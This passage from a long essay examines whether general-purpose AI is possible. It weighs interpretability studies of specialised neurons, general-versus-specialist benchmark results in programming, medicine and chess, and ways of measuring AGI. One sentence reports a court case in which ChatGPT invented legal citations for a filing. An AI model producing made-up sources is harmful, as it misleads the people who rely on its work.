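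All of this concerns an animal with one short life to learn in. A language model learns by predicting text, which gives it the same standard of success on every subject, and the text records what millions of people found out and which courses of action they thought worth considering. Pinker himself estimated that GPT-3's training text ran to 500 billion words, which would take about 10,000 years to speak aloud, while children need only about three years to become fairly good at language. He took this as evidence that people don't learn language the way GPT-3 does. If he is right, the gadget theory could be true of people and still be a poor guide to what a machine can learn from that much text.

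Kelly took his version from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, whose 1986 book *The Society of Mind* describes a mind as made up of many simple agents. Singh (2003) writes in *Examining the Society of Mind* that the theory attributes the brain's functions to thousands of specialised sub-systems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Kelly borrows Minsky's phrase and adds that people contain "multiple species of cognition". But Minsky was trying to explain how parts with no intelligence of their own could form an intelligent whole, and he hoped to build one. His theory therefore doesn't support the claim that specialised parts can't produce a general mind.

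In a later Technium essay, *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, Kelly compares intelligence to water, which people thought was an element until they learned to split it. He expects intelligence to be a compound of dozens or hundreds of cognitive elements, and he had ChatGPT draw up a provisional table of 49. His examples include long-term memory, logical deduction and advance planning. These are unlike Pinker's gadgets for finding food or bringing up children, because a person can use memory and deduction on almost any subject.

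### Method, machinery and abilities

A system can be general in its training method, its internal machinery or its resulting abilities, and it can have one kind of generality without the others. Engineers can use much the same method to train a program that only plays Go and another that writes essays. Specialised machinery can also produce broad abilities, just as a town's baker, plumber and doctor can together meet most of the residents' needs even though none of them can do the others' jobs.

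Pinker's claim about gadgets is about how intelligence is built. It would support the no-generalist claim, which is about abilities, only if a machine made of specialised parts couldn't do many different things. His remark that there will be no "wonder algorithm" is about method, and it suggests that engineers would have to build or train each gadget for its own purpose.

### How one objective produces many abilities

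Language models are strong evidence against that suggestion, because they are trained with a single objective that covers every subject in the training text: reducing the total error (the *loss*) in predicting the next token. Suppose the text contains "86 + 16 =". A network that has learned only that the next number is a sum of two two-digit numbers might spread its probability evenly over the 179 possible answers, from 20 to 198. Its loss on the answer would then be log₂ 179, or about 7.5 bits. For a network that can add, the loss would be almost zero. A network could also achieve this by memorising all 8,100 sums of this kind, but a procedure for adding also works on sums that never appear in the text.

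Nobody tells the network to learn addition. After each batch of text, the training program calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect it, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Let *a* be the part of the gradient that comes from arithmetic and *f* the part that comes from French. A small step of size η then changes the loss on arithmetic by about

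−η(a·a + a·f)

The term a·a is never negative, so examples of arithmetic improve arithmetic. To get a·f, one multiplies the two pulls on each parameter and adds up the results. If French and arithmetic mostly pull the parameters in the same direction, a·f is positive and the French text helps with arithmetic. If they pull in opposite directions, the French text undoes some of the progress on arithmetic. If they depend on different parameters, a·f is zero and training on one doesn't affect the other. One training method can therefore produce shared parts for tasks that have something in common and separate parts for tasks that conflict.

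*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses a detective novel to explain why a single objective requires so many abilities. To predict the words near the end of the novel, a network may have to narrow down the suspects by deduction, work out their motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window, while also parsing the sentences. The paper suggests that having to do all this at once, without interference, pushes a network to divide the work among different neurons.

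Kelly has since accepted part of this account. In *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, published on the Technium, he writes that nobody programmed logical deduction into language models, and that they learned it from the structure of essays, debates and scientific papers.

Developers target particular abilities by choosing the training text and later adding exercises in programming or mathematics. They design the exercises, but training produces the mechanisms that solve them.

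### Language units and reasoning units

A general training method could produce specialised parts within a network, and researchers look for them by *ablation*. They switch off some of the network's neurons or other small units, or replace their outputs, and see which abilities get worse.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the brain. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and picked out the 1% of units that responded most selectively to the sentences. A Mistral model with those units switched off continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". It still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were switched off instead. Ten models all showed this kind of drastic damage. The same approach found specialised units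 for reasoning in only three models, and for social inference in only four.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) object that the damage may have little to do with language. A few units in these networks have outputs up to twenty times larger than others in the same layer, and a search for large differences tends to select them. Even rounding these outputs can wreck a model, so switching the units off would probably damage everything it does.

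Hanna and colleagues instead searched for *circuits*, small sets of connections that can reproduce most of a model's performance on a task (here at least 85%) when the rest of the model receives the wrong input. They compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five concerned its use, such as recalling a country's capital.

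The median overlap between two circuits was 0.11, measured as the connections they share divided by all the connections in either. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about a fifth of their connections. The circuit for subject-verb agreement takes up 0.71% of a model's connections, and one for tracking coloured objects takes up 3%. Even two random circuits of the larger size would overlap by less than 0.02, so the circuits share more than chance would predict. But circuits for two tasks about form overlapped by only 0.15, hardly more than the rest, which is evidence against a single language module. Another measure did separate tasks about form from tasks about use, since a circuit for one task about form performed other tasks about form better than it performed tasks about use.

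Han and colleagues found a much clearer division in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They tested the models on 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. On average, two tasks shared 12.9% of these neurons if they were in the same domain and 3.0% if they were in different domains.

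They then disrupted the neurons that mattered for one task and measured how far accuracy fell on others.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Nobody designed these divisions, and nothing in the training objective rewards a network for using few neurons at a time. The divisions are the best evidence so far that language models contain something like Pinker's gadgets.

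But the method probably exaggerates the separation. It compares a model's behaviour on two nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gives each neuron a score:

(output on the original − output on the alternative) × effect of the neuron on the answer

A neuron that is equally active on both problems scores zero, even if the model couldn't do either sum without it. The score therefore can't detect any machinery that a model uses in the same way for every problem. The 3.0% overlap in important neurons between tasks from different domains is small, but it is at least thirty times what chance would produce, since random sets containing 0.1% of the neurons would share about 0.1% of their members or less.

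A more general reason for caution is that common methods for interpreting AI can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Han and colleagues guarded against such misleading results partly by repeating their analysis on GPT-2, an old model that can't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

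### Shared circuits for languages and sums

Translation is a good test of whether a general model is a bundle of special-purpose parts, because a model could learn English, French and Chinese separately. In 2025 Anthropic examined this in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which is to train a more interpretable stand-in for parts of the network and trace how its components affect one another as it processes a prompt. When asked for the opposite of "small" in three languages, the model used similar circuits (Willison, 2025). It activated the same representations of smallness and oppositeness in each language, then expressed the answer in the language of the question.

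Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that some circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku were specific to one language and others were language-independent. The language-independent circuits were more prominent in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this difference is the opposite of what we would expect if models became more capable only by adding a special-purpose part for each new task.

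Arithmetic showed specialisation on a smaller scale. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one of which estimates the answer while the other works out its last digit. Both paths are highly specialised, but Anthropic found the same addition circuitry at work in very different contexts, so it is not limited to one subject.

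Work on other models has also found a mixture of shared and specialized parts. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) identified the 1% of parameters that mattered most to English, Chinese and French together, and the 1% that mattered most to each. Setting the shared parameters to zero made next-word prediction worse by several orders of magnitude, while zeroing the language-specific ones did more selective damage. The crude method may explain part of this contrast, since Hanna and colleagues warn that setting values to zero can break a network for unrelated reasons.

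*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 models. Disrupting neurons selective for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all of them, but disrupting neurons selective for English reliably hurt English more than Chinese in only five. How cleanly the two languages appeared to separate depended on how the analysis measured a neuron's importance. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) isolated separate circuits for functions such as grammatical fluency, but found that the patterns of impairment were densely entangled.

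### What single neurons do

Until recently, most interpretability researchers believed that a single neuron usually mixes unrelated concepts, because a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons. If so, individual neurons would be too jumbled to count as gadgets. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, challenged this belief in October 2026. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. (A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output.)

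Cammarata thinks that many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs grow out of its original job during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

A neuron with one function can still be used across several subjects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done in Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in a Llama model that helps produce the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A part specialised for computer security would not also be used for the Bible. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found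 that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a fact seldom has its own dedicated neuron.

Each prediction also draws on many neurons, though they are a small share of the total. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model at every step, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. This makes the model look like a collection of specialists, most of them idle at any moment.

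inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on lost accuracy to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore more selective in relative terms, while each of their predictions depends on more parts working together.

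### Why a bundle can be general-purpose

Pinker was right that intelligence needs mechanisms and that a system has to acquire knowledge of each subject. Language models contain many specialised mechanisms. Nobody has found a single component that makes a model good at everything, and the general factor in benchmark scores isn't such a component.

The evidence gives much less support to the idea that each part serves only one domain. The parts specialise in particular jobs, but many domains involve the same job. Addition is useful in both physics and bookkeeping, and even the "John" neuron is used in more than one subject. Han and colleagues' groups of neurons handle language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and a murder trial requires all four.

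A model with reusable parts can handle far more kinds of task than it has parts. If it had 40 parts and each kind of task needed a different set of three, there would be 9,880 possible sets (40 × 39 × 38 / 6). Many of these would be useless, and real networks don't divide so neatly, but a list of specialised parts is still a poor guide to the range of the whole system. The parts must also work together, and training on mixed text encourages this because the model often needs several of them at once for a single passage.

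Some developers deliberately divide their models into parts. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, such as the one Tigges and colleagues studied, the network sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, mainly to save computation. These models are about the closest engineers have come to building a language model out of special-purpose parts, and they can still write, translate and program.

Whether an AI is general-purpose depends on what it can do, so a collection of special-purpose parts qualifies if together they can do enough different things well. Pinker could reply that such a model merely has a large collection of gadgets, none of which is "general intelligence". That would be a fair objection to the view that generality is an ingredient engineers can add more of, but not to calling the model general-purpose.

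## Do specialised systems beat general ones?

A system can be competent at a wide range of tasks and still do worse than a specialised system at every one of them. Kelly claims that general systems always will. If he is right, general-purpose AI can exist, but anyone with an important job to do should use a system built for that job.

### The case for specialists

Kelly treats the claim that specialised systems beat general ones as a rule of engineering. He writes on The Technium that "You can only have tradeoffs", but gives no example of a general AI that lost to a specialist. In 2017 there were hardly any general AI systems to test. Pinker asks what a general system would be for. In the 2022 essay that Aaronson published, Pinker proposes building the best possible autonomous vehicle, translator, dishwasher-emptier, baby-sitter or protein-folding predictor, and asks who cares whether the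 best driver would also be a good baby-sitter. Later, on Walker's podcast with Deutsch, he made the same point about ChatGPT and driving.

Goldfeder and colleagues make the fullest case for specialised systems. They begin with ecology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one. Markets similarly eliminate firms that perform too badly, and customers will abandon AI models that are too costly, unreliable or inaccurate for their work. In machine learning, training a network on one task can make it worse at another, which is called negative transfer. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. They doubt that an AI built to predict protein shapes and also fold laundry would match it.

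Rats and supermarkets weaken the analogies, since both are generalists that have done well. Goldfeder and colleagues also grant that a general system might match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each task to a different part of its network. They could then credit any win by a general model to the specialists inside it, even though a customer who chose that model over a specialised product would still be choosing the general one.

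### Equal budgets and nothing shared

A simple model shows when the argument works. Suppose one developer spends a training budget *S* on a single task, while another divides a budget *G* equally among *n* tasks. Let *t* be the fraction of the training on any other task that carries over to the specialist's task. The general system's effective training on that task is then

E = (G / n) × (1 + (n − 1)t)

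If both systems use their training equally well, the general one wins when E is greater than S. With equal budgets, it loses whenever *t* is less than 1, as Kelly says. With 100 tasks and no training carried over between them, its developer would need 100 times the specialist's budget to match the specialist. That falls to about 9 times if a tenth of the training carries over, and to about twice if half does. Negative transfer raises the requirement, to 198 times the specialist's budget at *t* = −0.005.

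The argument holds only if both systems have roughly equal resources and learning other tasks brings little or no benefit, and neither condition is safe to assume. The maker of a general model can recover its costs from customers in every field, so it can spend far more than a company that sells to one. Reading, arithmetic and following instructions are useful in nearly every kind of office work, so *t* is unlikely to be zero there. The argument also assumes that the specialist's developer can always find more relevant examples. In a field with little data, extra spending may barely improve the specialist, and a general model could win on an equal budget.

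Many of today's specialised systems are general language models that developers have trained further on one subject. Comparing them with general systems therefore tests whether extra training on a subject improves performance in it, and it usually does. In this sense, specialised systems often beat general ones, although most of their ability comes from the general model they were built on.

### The programming olympiad

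OpenAI tested both kinds of comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It built o1-ioi, a specialised version of o1, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. o1 is a general model trained to reason at length before answering. The engineers trained it further on hard programming problems and designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit.

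The organisers divide each olympiad problem into subtasks, and in that procedure o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each one. It ran the programs on 256 random test inputs, grouped those that gave identical outputs, and scored the groups using a learned measure of quality and penalties for failed tests. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as human contestants.

OpenAI also compared the systems in simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site.

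| System | Codeforces rating | Position among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general model that does not reason at length | 808 | 11th percentile |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th percentile |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd percentile |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th percentile |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th percentile |
| o3, a later general model | 2724 | 99.8th percentile |

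Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and most of the gain came from the selection procedure. But o3, the next general model, rated 1,051 points above o1 without any selection procedure designed for programming. In the Elo system, on which ratings like these are based, a lead of *D* points gives the stronger side an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

By that formula, o3's lead of 510 points over the finished specialist means it should come out ahead about 95% of the time.

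o3 also beat o1-ioi on the olympiad problems. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 needed only about 1,000 attempts per problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 on which the model had done the most computation. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check answers that were hard to verify by writing a second, slow but simple program and comparing the two programs' outputs.

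This refutes Kelly's maxim as a universal rule, since a general system outperformed a specialised one. It doesn't show that generality is itself an advantage, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, and a version of o3 specialised in the same way might have done even better. Developers continue to specialise models for these contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a complete pipeline for doing so, from collecting problems to refining answers during the contest, and reports results on the 2025 and 2026 olympiads.

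### Two studies of medical AI

In medicine, two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about much the same products. Both included OpenEvidence, a language-model tool for doctors that its developer trained on medical literature.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three general models on 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. In each comparison, a doctor from the relevant specialty saw two answers without knowing which systems had written them. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each system won minus the percentage it lost.

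| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence, the specialist system, also led on source quality, completeness, and how easily doctors could verify its answers. Even against GPT-5.5, the weakest of the three, doctors judged OpenEvidence more accurate only 45% of the time and less accurate 15% of the time, and rated the two about equal in the remaining cases.

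Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found that general models outperformed specialised tools. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that they tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. A panel of AI models graded the answers to 500 benchmark questions, and doctors graded the answers to 100 real questions. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and objecting that the benchmark answers might have been in the general models' training data. Oermann stands by the study and says the team disclosed its relevant interests.

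Feng and colleagues' study also has a conflict of interest, because OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 completed the evaluation. Doctors without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, though less strongly. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark.

The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took their main set from OpenEvidence's users, and they report that Oermann's team took its real questions from a hospital version of ChatGPT. So each kind of system won on questions that doctors had chosen to ask it. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. If other doctors do the same, each set of questions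 favoured the product it came from, and neither study shows which is better overall.

Other medical comparisons don't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of model age and size. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, found that most medical language models did worse than general ones, partly because their developers had built them on outdated general models. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found most medical models no better than several general ones, but cautions that this doesn't show medical training is useless, since the general models were often newer and larger.

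Specialised systems have a clearer advantage on narrow, exacting tasks, such as matching each term in a medical text to the right entry in a standard vocabulary, where a plausible answer can still be wrong. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports that general models were less accurate at this than systems built for it, and often invented entries.

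### Chess, proteins and driving

Specialised systems still beat general ones decisively at chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates how general models would rate on Lichess, a popular chess site. It puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) notes that the paper gives a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero a rating of 2987. By the Elo formula, Gemini would score about 1% against that network, which has only 240 million parameters and reaches this level without searching through future moves.

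Complete chess engines also use search, and they are stronger still. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, though on a computer-chess scale that isn't comparable with Lichess ratings. Companies have released newer general models than the two Bhaskar and colleagues tested, and these may play better, but they would have to be much better to match the engines.

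The conditions behind Kelly's argument nearly hold in chess. A chess program can generate as many practice games as its developers can pay for, and knowing French or contract law does little to help it choose a move.

Specialised systems also lead in predicting protein structure, though their lead is less secure. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts how AlphaFold 2 far surpassed earlier systems in a blind test in 2020, and how AlphaFold 3 extended the task to predicting how proteins combine with DNA, drugs and other molecules. The leading specialised system has thus become more general within its field.

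General language models have begun to predict protein structures too. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen to work out the shape of single protein chains. A specialised component produces the final structure, but everything it receives about the protein comes from Qwen's internal states. The system scored lower on long chains than the systems they compared it with. The training also lowered Qwen's accuracy on 350 academic and professional questions from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 fewer correct answers. Kelly and Goldfeder predict this kind of tradeoff. *RumiFold* (2026) also uses a general-purpose language model as the main body of a protein-folding system.

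The size of the tradeoff varies, however. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, which Google made by training its general Gemma 3 models on medical data. MedGemma scored only slightly lower than Gemma 3 on general benchmarks, and it beat general models many times its size on medical images.

Specialised systems also still lead in driving, so Pinker's advice to Deutsch was sound there. When Pinker wrote in Popular Science in 2018, self-driving cars were not ready for city streets. Waymo has since launched driverless taxis in several American cities, using software developed for driving. A car has to respond to a cyclist in a fraction of a second, so a model that reasons for half a minute before answering is badly suited to the job, however broad its knowledge.

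### When the general system calls a specialist

A language model can call other programs, so general and specialised systems are not always separate. OpenAI trained o1 to write and run code, and Feng and colleagues let the general models search the web. A language model connected to Stockfish could play chess as well as Stockfish does by sending it each position and playing the move it returns.

Whether this counts as a win for the general system depends on why we are comparing them. Someone who only wants good chess moves doesn't need to know which part of the system found them, but a researcher testing whether one learner can master both chess and law should disconnect Stockfish first. Kelly's maxim is about what a general unit can do, and a unit that includes the specialist can do whatever the specialist does, as long as it calls the specialist when needed. Suppose the specialist gets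 99% of one kind of problem right, the language model alone gets 70%, and the model calls the specialist 95% of the time. The combination gets 97.6% right, which is slightly worse than the specialist and much better than the language model alone.

QUEEN, a system by Bhaskar and colleagues, connects the Leela chess network to a small language model that reads the network's internal states and explains its moves in English. QUEEN rates 2697, which is 290 points below Leela alone, so it loses some playing strength by putting the network's judgement into words. Novaknown reports that the language model rated only 514 without Leela and lost all 32 of its games. QUEEN's chess ability therefore comes almost entirely from Leela, which can't explain its moves on its own.

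General models can also write specialised programs, and a model that can write the one it needs doesn't have to be good at the task itself. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model an hour to program a bot that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote bots that won only 7% of their games against the three strongest bots written by people. Human programmers still had a large advantage, though an hour is a short time to write a StarCraft bot.

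Goldfeder and colleagues would welcome such combinations, since they recommend building larger systems from specialised ones, but they want engineers to design the coordination. When a language model selects the tool for each problem instead, the coordinator is a general system.

### The price of a specialist

Pinker's question about who would want a general system is partly about cost. Deutsch's washing machine runs on a cheap general chip, while Pinker's video games need a specialised one. The choice of chip depends on how often people use the device and how much performance they need.

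The same sum applies to AI. Let *B* be the extra cost of building a specialist, and let *g* and *s* be the costs of each use of the general and the specialised system. If both do the job well enough, the specialist is cheaper only when the number of uses is greater than

B / (g − s)

MedGemma's smallest version costs 500 times less to run than the most expensive general model it was compared with. If, to use invented prices, the general model cost 50 cents per use, the specialist cost a tenth of a cent, and building the specialist cost a million dollars, the specialist would pay for itself after about two million uses. A hospital network that analyses images all day might reach that number, but a person who needs help with one lease, one spreadsheet and one letter to the council would not.

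The cost of building a specialised system also recurs because general models improve quickly. Its owner has to rebuild it on a newer model or let it fall behind, as happened to many of the medical models in *BRIDGE*.

A general system therefore has a market even if Pinker is right that nobody needs a driver who can baby-sit. Much of its value comes from the large number of small jobs that are too rare or varied for anyone to build a specialised system for them. Doctors use both kinds, even though they have good specialised tools. Spichak reports that more than 80% of physicians use AI in their practice and that 40% use OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, by the company's own estimate. Many hospitals are also introducing assistants built on general models.

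### Pinker's forecasts about AI products

Pinker was mistaken when he wrote in 2018 that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build AGI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which Seth Baum completed in 2017, identified 45 of them in 30 countries. Most were small or medium-sized, but the three largest included DeepMind and OpenAI. By 2020 there were 72 projects in 37 countries, according to the institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Pinker also thought such a project would be commercially dubious. He may have had an omniscient machine in mind, but companies trying to build AGI have found plenty of customers for the general-purpose models they produce along the way.

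His description of AI systems as idiot savants has dated more than his remarks on driving. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost to the specialist in both Feng and colleagues' medical study and Bhaskar and colleagues' chess ratings. But doctors often rated its answers as highly as the specialist's, and it plays a respectable game of chess. The Leela network would easily beat it at chess but can't answer a question about kidney disease, and in 2018 nearly every AI system was similarly narrow.

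In June 2022 Pinker wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write an article or a legal brief, "except to show how well the program can spoof one". He thought this was because GPT-3 extrapolated text, whereas people use language to express and understand intentions, and its designers had given it no way to represent them. Five months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was still a text predictor, but further training had made it much better at doing what users asked.

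By 2026 both Gmail and Outlook offered to draft replies with a language model, and lawyers were using general models for research and drafting. Some had trusted them too much, and in June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. This supports Pinker's doubts about the reliability of such systems, but the lawyers had wanted help with their work, not a demonstration of how well a program could spoof a brief.

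## How uneven are the abilities of today's models?

A system can lose to specialists and still be general-purpose, but it might not be if it fails at things nearly everyone can do. Kelly predicted that no AI would be general-purpose and, more modestly, that AIs would overtake people in many dimensions but "no one entity will do all we do better". Both forecasts depend on how large the gaps in a system's abilities are, so testing them requires measuring each ability separately, because an overall score can hide those gaps.

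### Ten domains and a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) profiles the abilities of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The paper defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and as proficient as that of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory combines a general factor, *g*, with many dimensions, placing a set of broad abilities beneath *g* and dozens of narrow abilities beneath those.

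Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten broad domains 10 points and divide the points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction counts for 4 points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs for 2 each, and planning and adapting to unstated rules for 1 each. They describe kinds of task instead of fixing a set of questions, and people grade the answers, so two graders may reach different totals.

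| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of invented words in order | 2 | 4 |
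| Long-term memory storage | Recall what the user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way out of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 earned full marks in two of the ten domains and none in storing long-term memories. GPT-4's scores are also very uneven. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 in seven domains and equally well in the other three, so we can call it more capable without deciding how much each domain matters. The version of GPT-4 tested could not see or hear, so some of its zeros don't reflect poor thinking.

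Hendrycks and colleagues describe a perfect score as mastery of every area tested. This is more than a college degree guarantees, and a deaf historian could not achieve it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers object that existing tests of progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) is more favourable, crediting the method for fixing the ten domains in advance so that a model can't pass by excelling at a convenient few.

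### What an average of 57% hides

A model that scored 5.7 points in every domain would have the same total as GPT-5 but would be a very different product. GPT-5's domain scores have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, compared with 2.7 for GPT-4, so by that measure the newer model is more uneven. But as a share of the average score, the standard deviation fell by almost half, from 99% to 55%. Whether models are becoming more uneven depends partly on which measure one uses.

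GPT-5 would score 90% if only the first four abilities in the table counted, but 23% if only speed and the two kinds of long-term memory did. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weighting is one of many possible choices and that the total could mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and so has a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for every ability.

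*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* applies stricter averages to the same domain scores, except that its total for GPT-5 is one point higher. It calculates the generalised mean for exponents from 1, which gives the ordinary average, down to −1, which heavily penalises low scores, and then averages the results. GPT-5 scores 58% on the ordinary average but 24% on this measure, and GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%.

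These lower figures depend heavily on how the calculation treats a zero. At an exponent of 0, the generalised mean becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. The paper avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. That result matches a replacement value of one millionth of full marks, whereas one thousandth would give about 31%. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 3 out of 10 would add only 3 percentage points to its ordinary average but would lift its geometric mean to about 55%. The geometric mean is useful as a warning that something is missing, but its exact value means little.

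### Two systems with the same average

An average score also doesn't show how hard the tasks were, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure capability separately from generality, meaning how evenly a system performs across tasks of equal difficulty. Suppose two systems attempt tasks in four domains, with one task at each difficulty level from 1 to 10.

| Domain | Hardest level the even system solves | Hardest level the uneven system solves |
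|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6 | 10 |
| Writing | 6 | 10 |
| Visual puzzles | 6 | 4 |
| Remembering past conversations | 6 | none |
| **Tasks solved** | **24 of 40** | **24 of 40** |

If each system also solves everything below its hardest level, both average 60% and have the same capability. By the formula of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, the even system's generality is infinite and the uneven system's is about 0.24. Unevenness narrows the range of domains in which a system can do easy work, but it can widen the range in which it can do hard work. If competence starts at level 5, the even system is competent in all four domains and the uneven one in only two. If the work is at level 8, the uneven system can still do it in two domains and the even system in none.

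GPT-5 resembles the uneven system, because it got full marks for mathematics and none for remembering earlier conversations. But the table isn't enough to calculate its generality, because Hendrycks and colleagues didn't grade the difficulty of their tasks on a common scale.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* comes closer to measuring unevenness in this way. The August 2026 study rates how much of each ability each question in a set of benchmarks demands, on a scale up to 5. It then uses these ratings to estimate an AI system's level on eight abilities.

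The study provides little evidence about the highest levels of ability. None of its questions requires level 5 of any ability, and few require level 4. Every question requires some language ability, but 97% require only level 1 or 2. Questions that require so little language ability can't distinguish a good writer from a superb one, so the profile might not show whether a system is much stronger in language than in everything else.

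### Gaps within one subject

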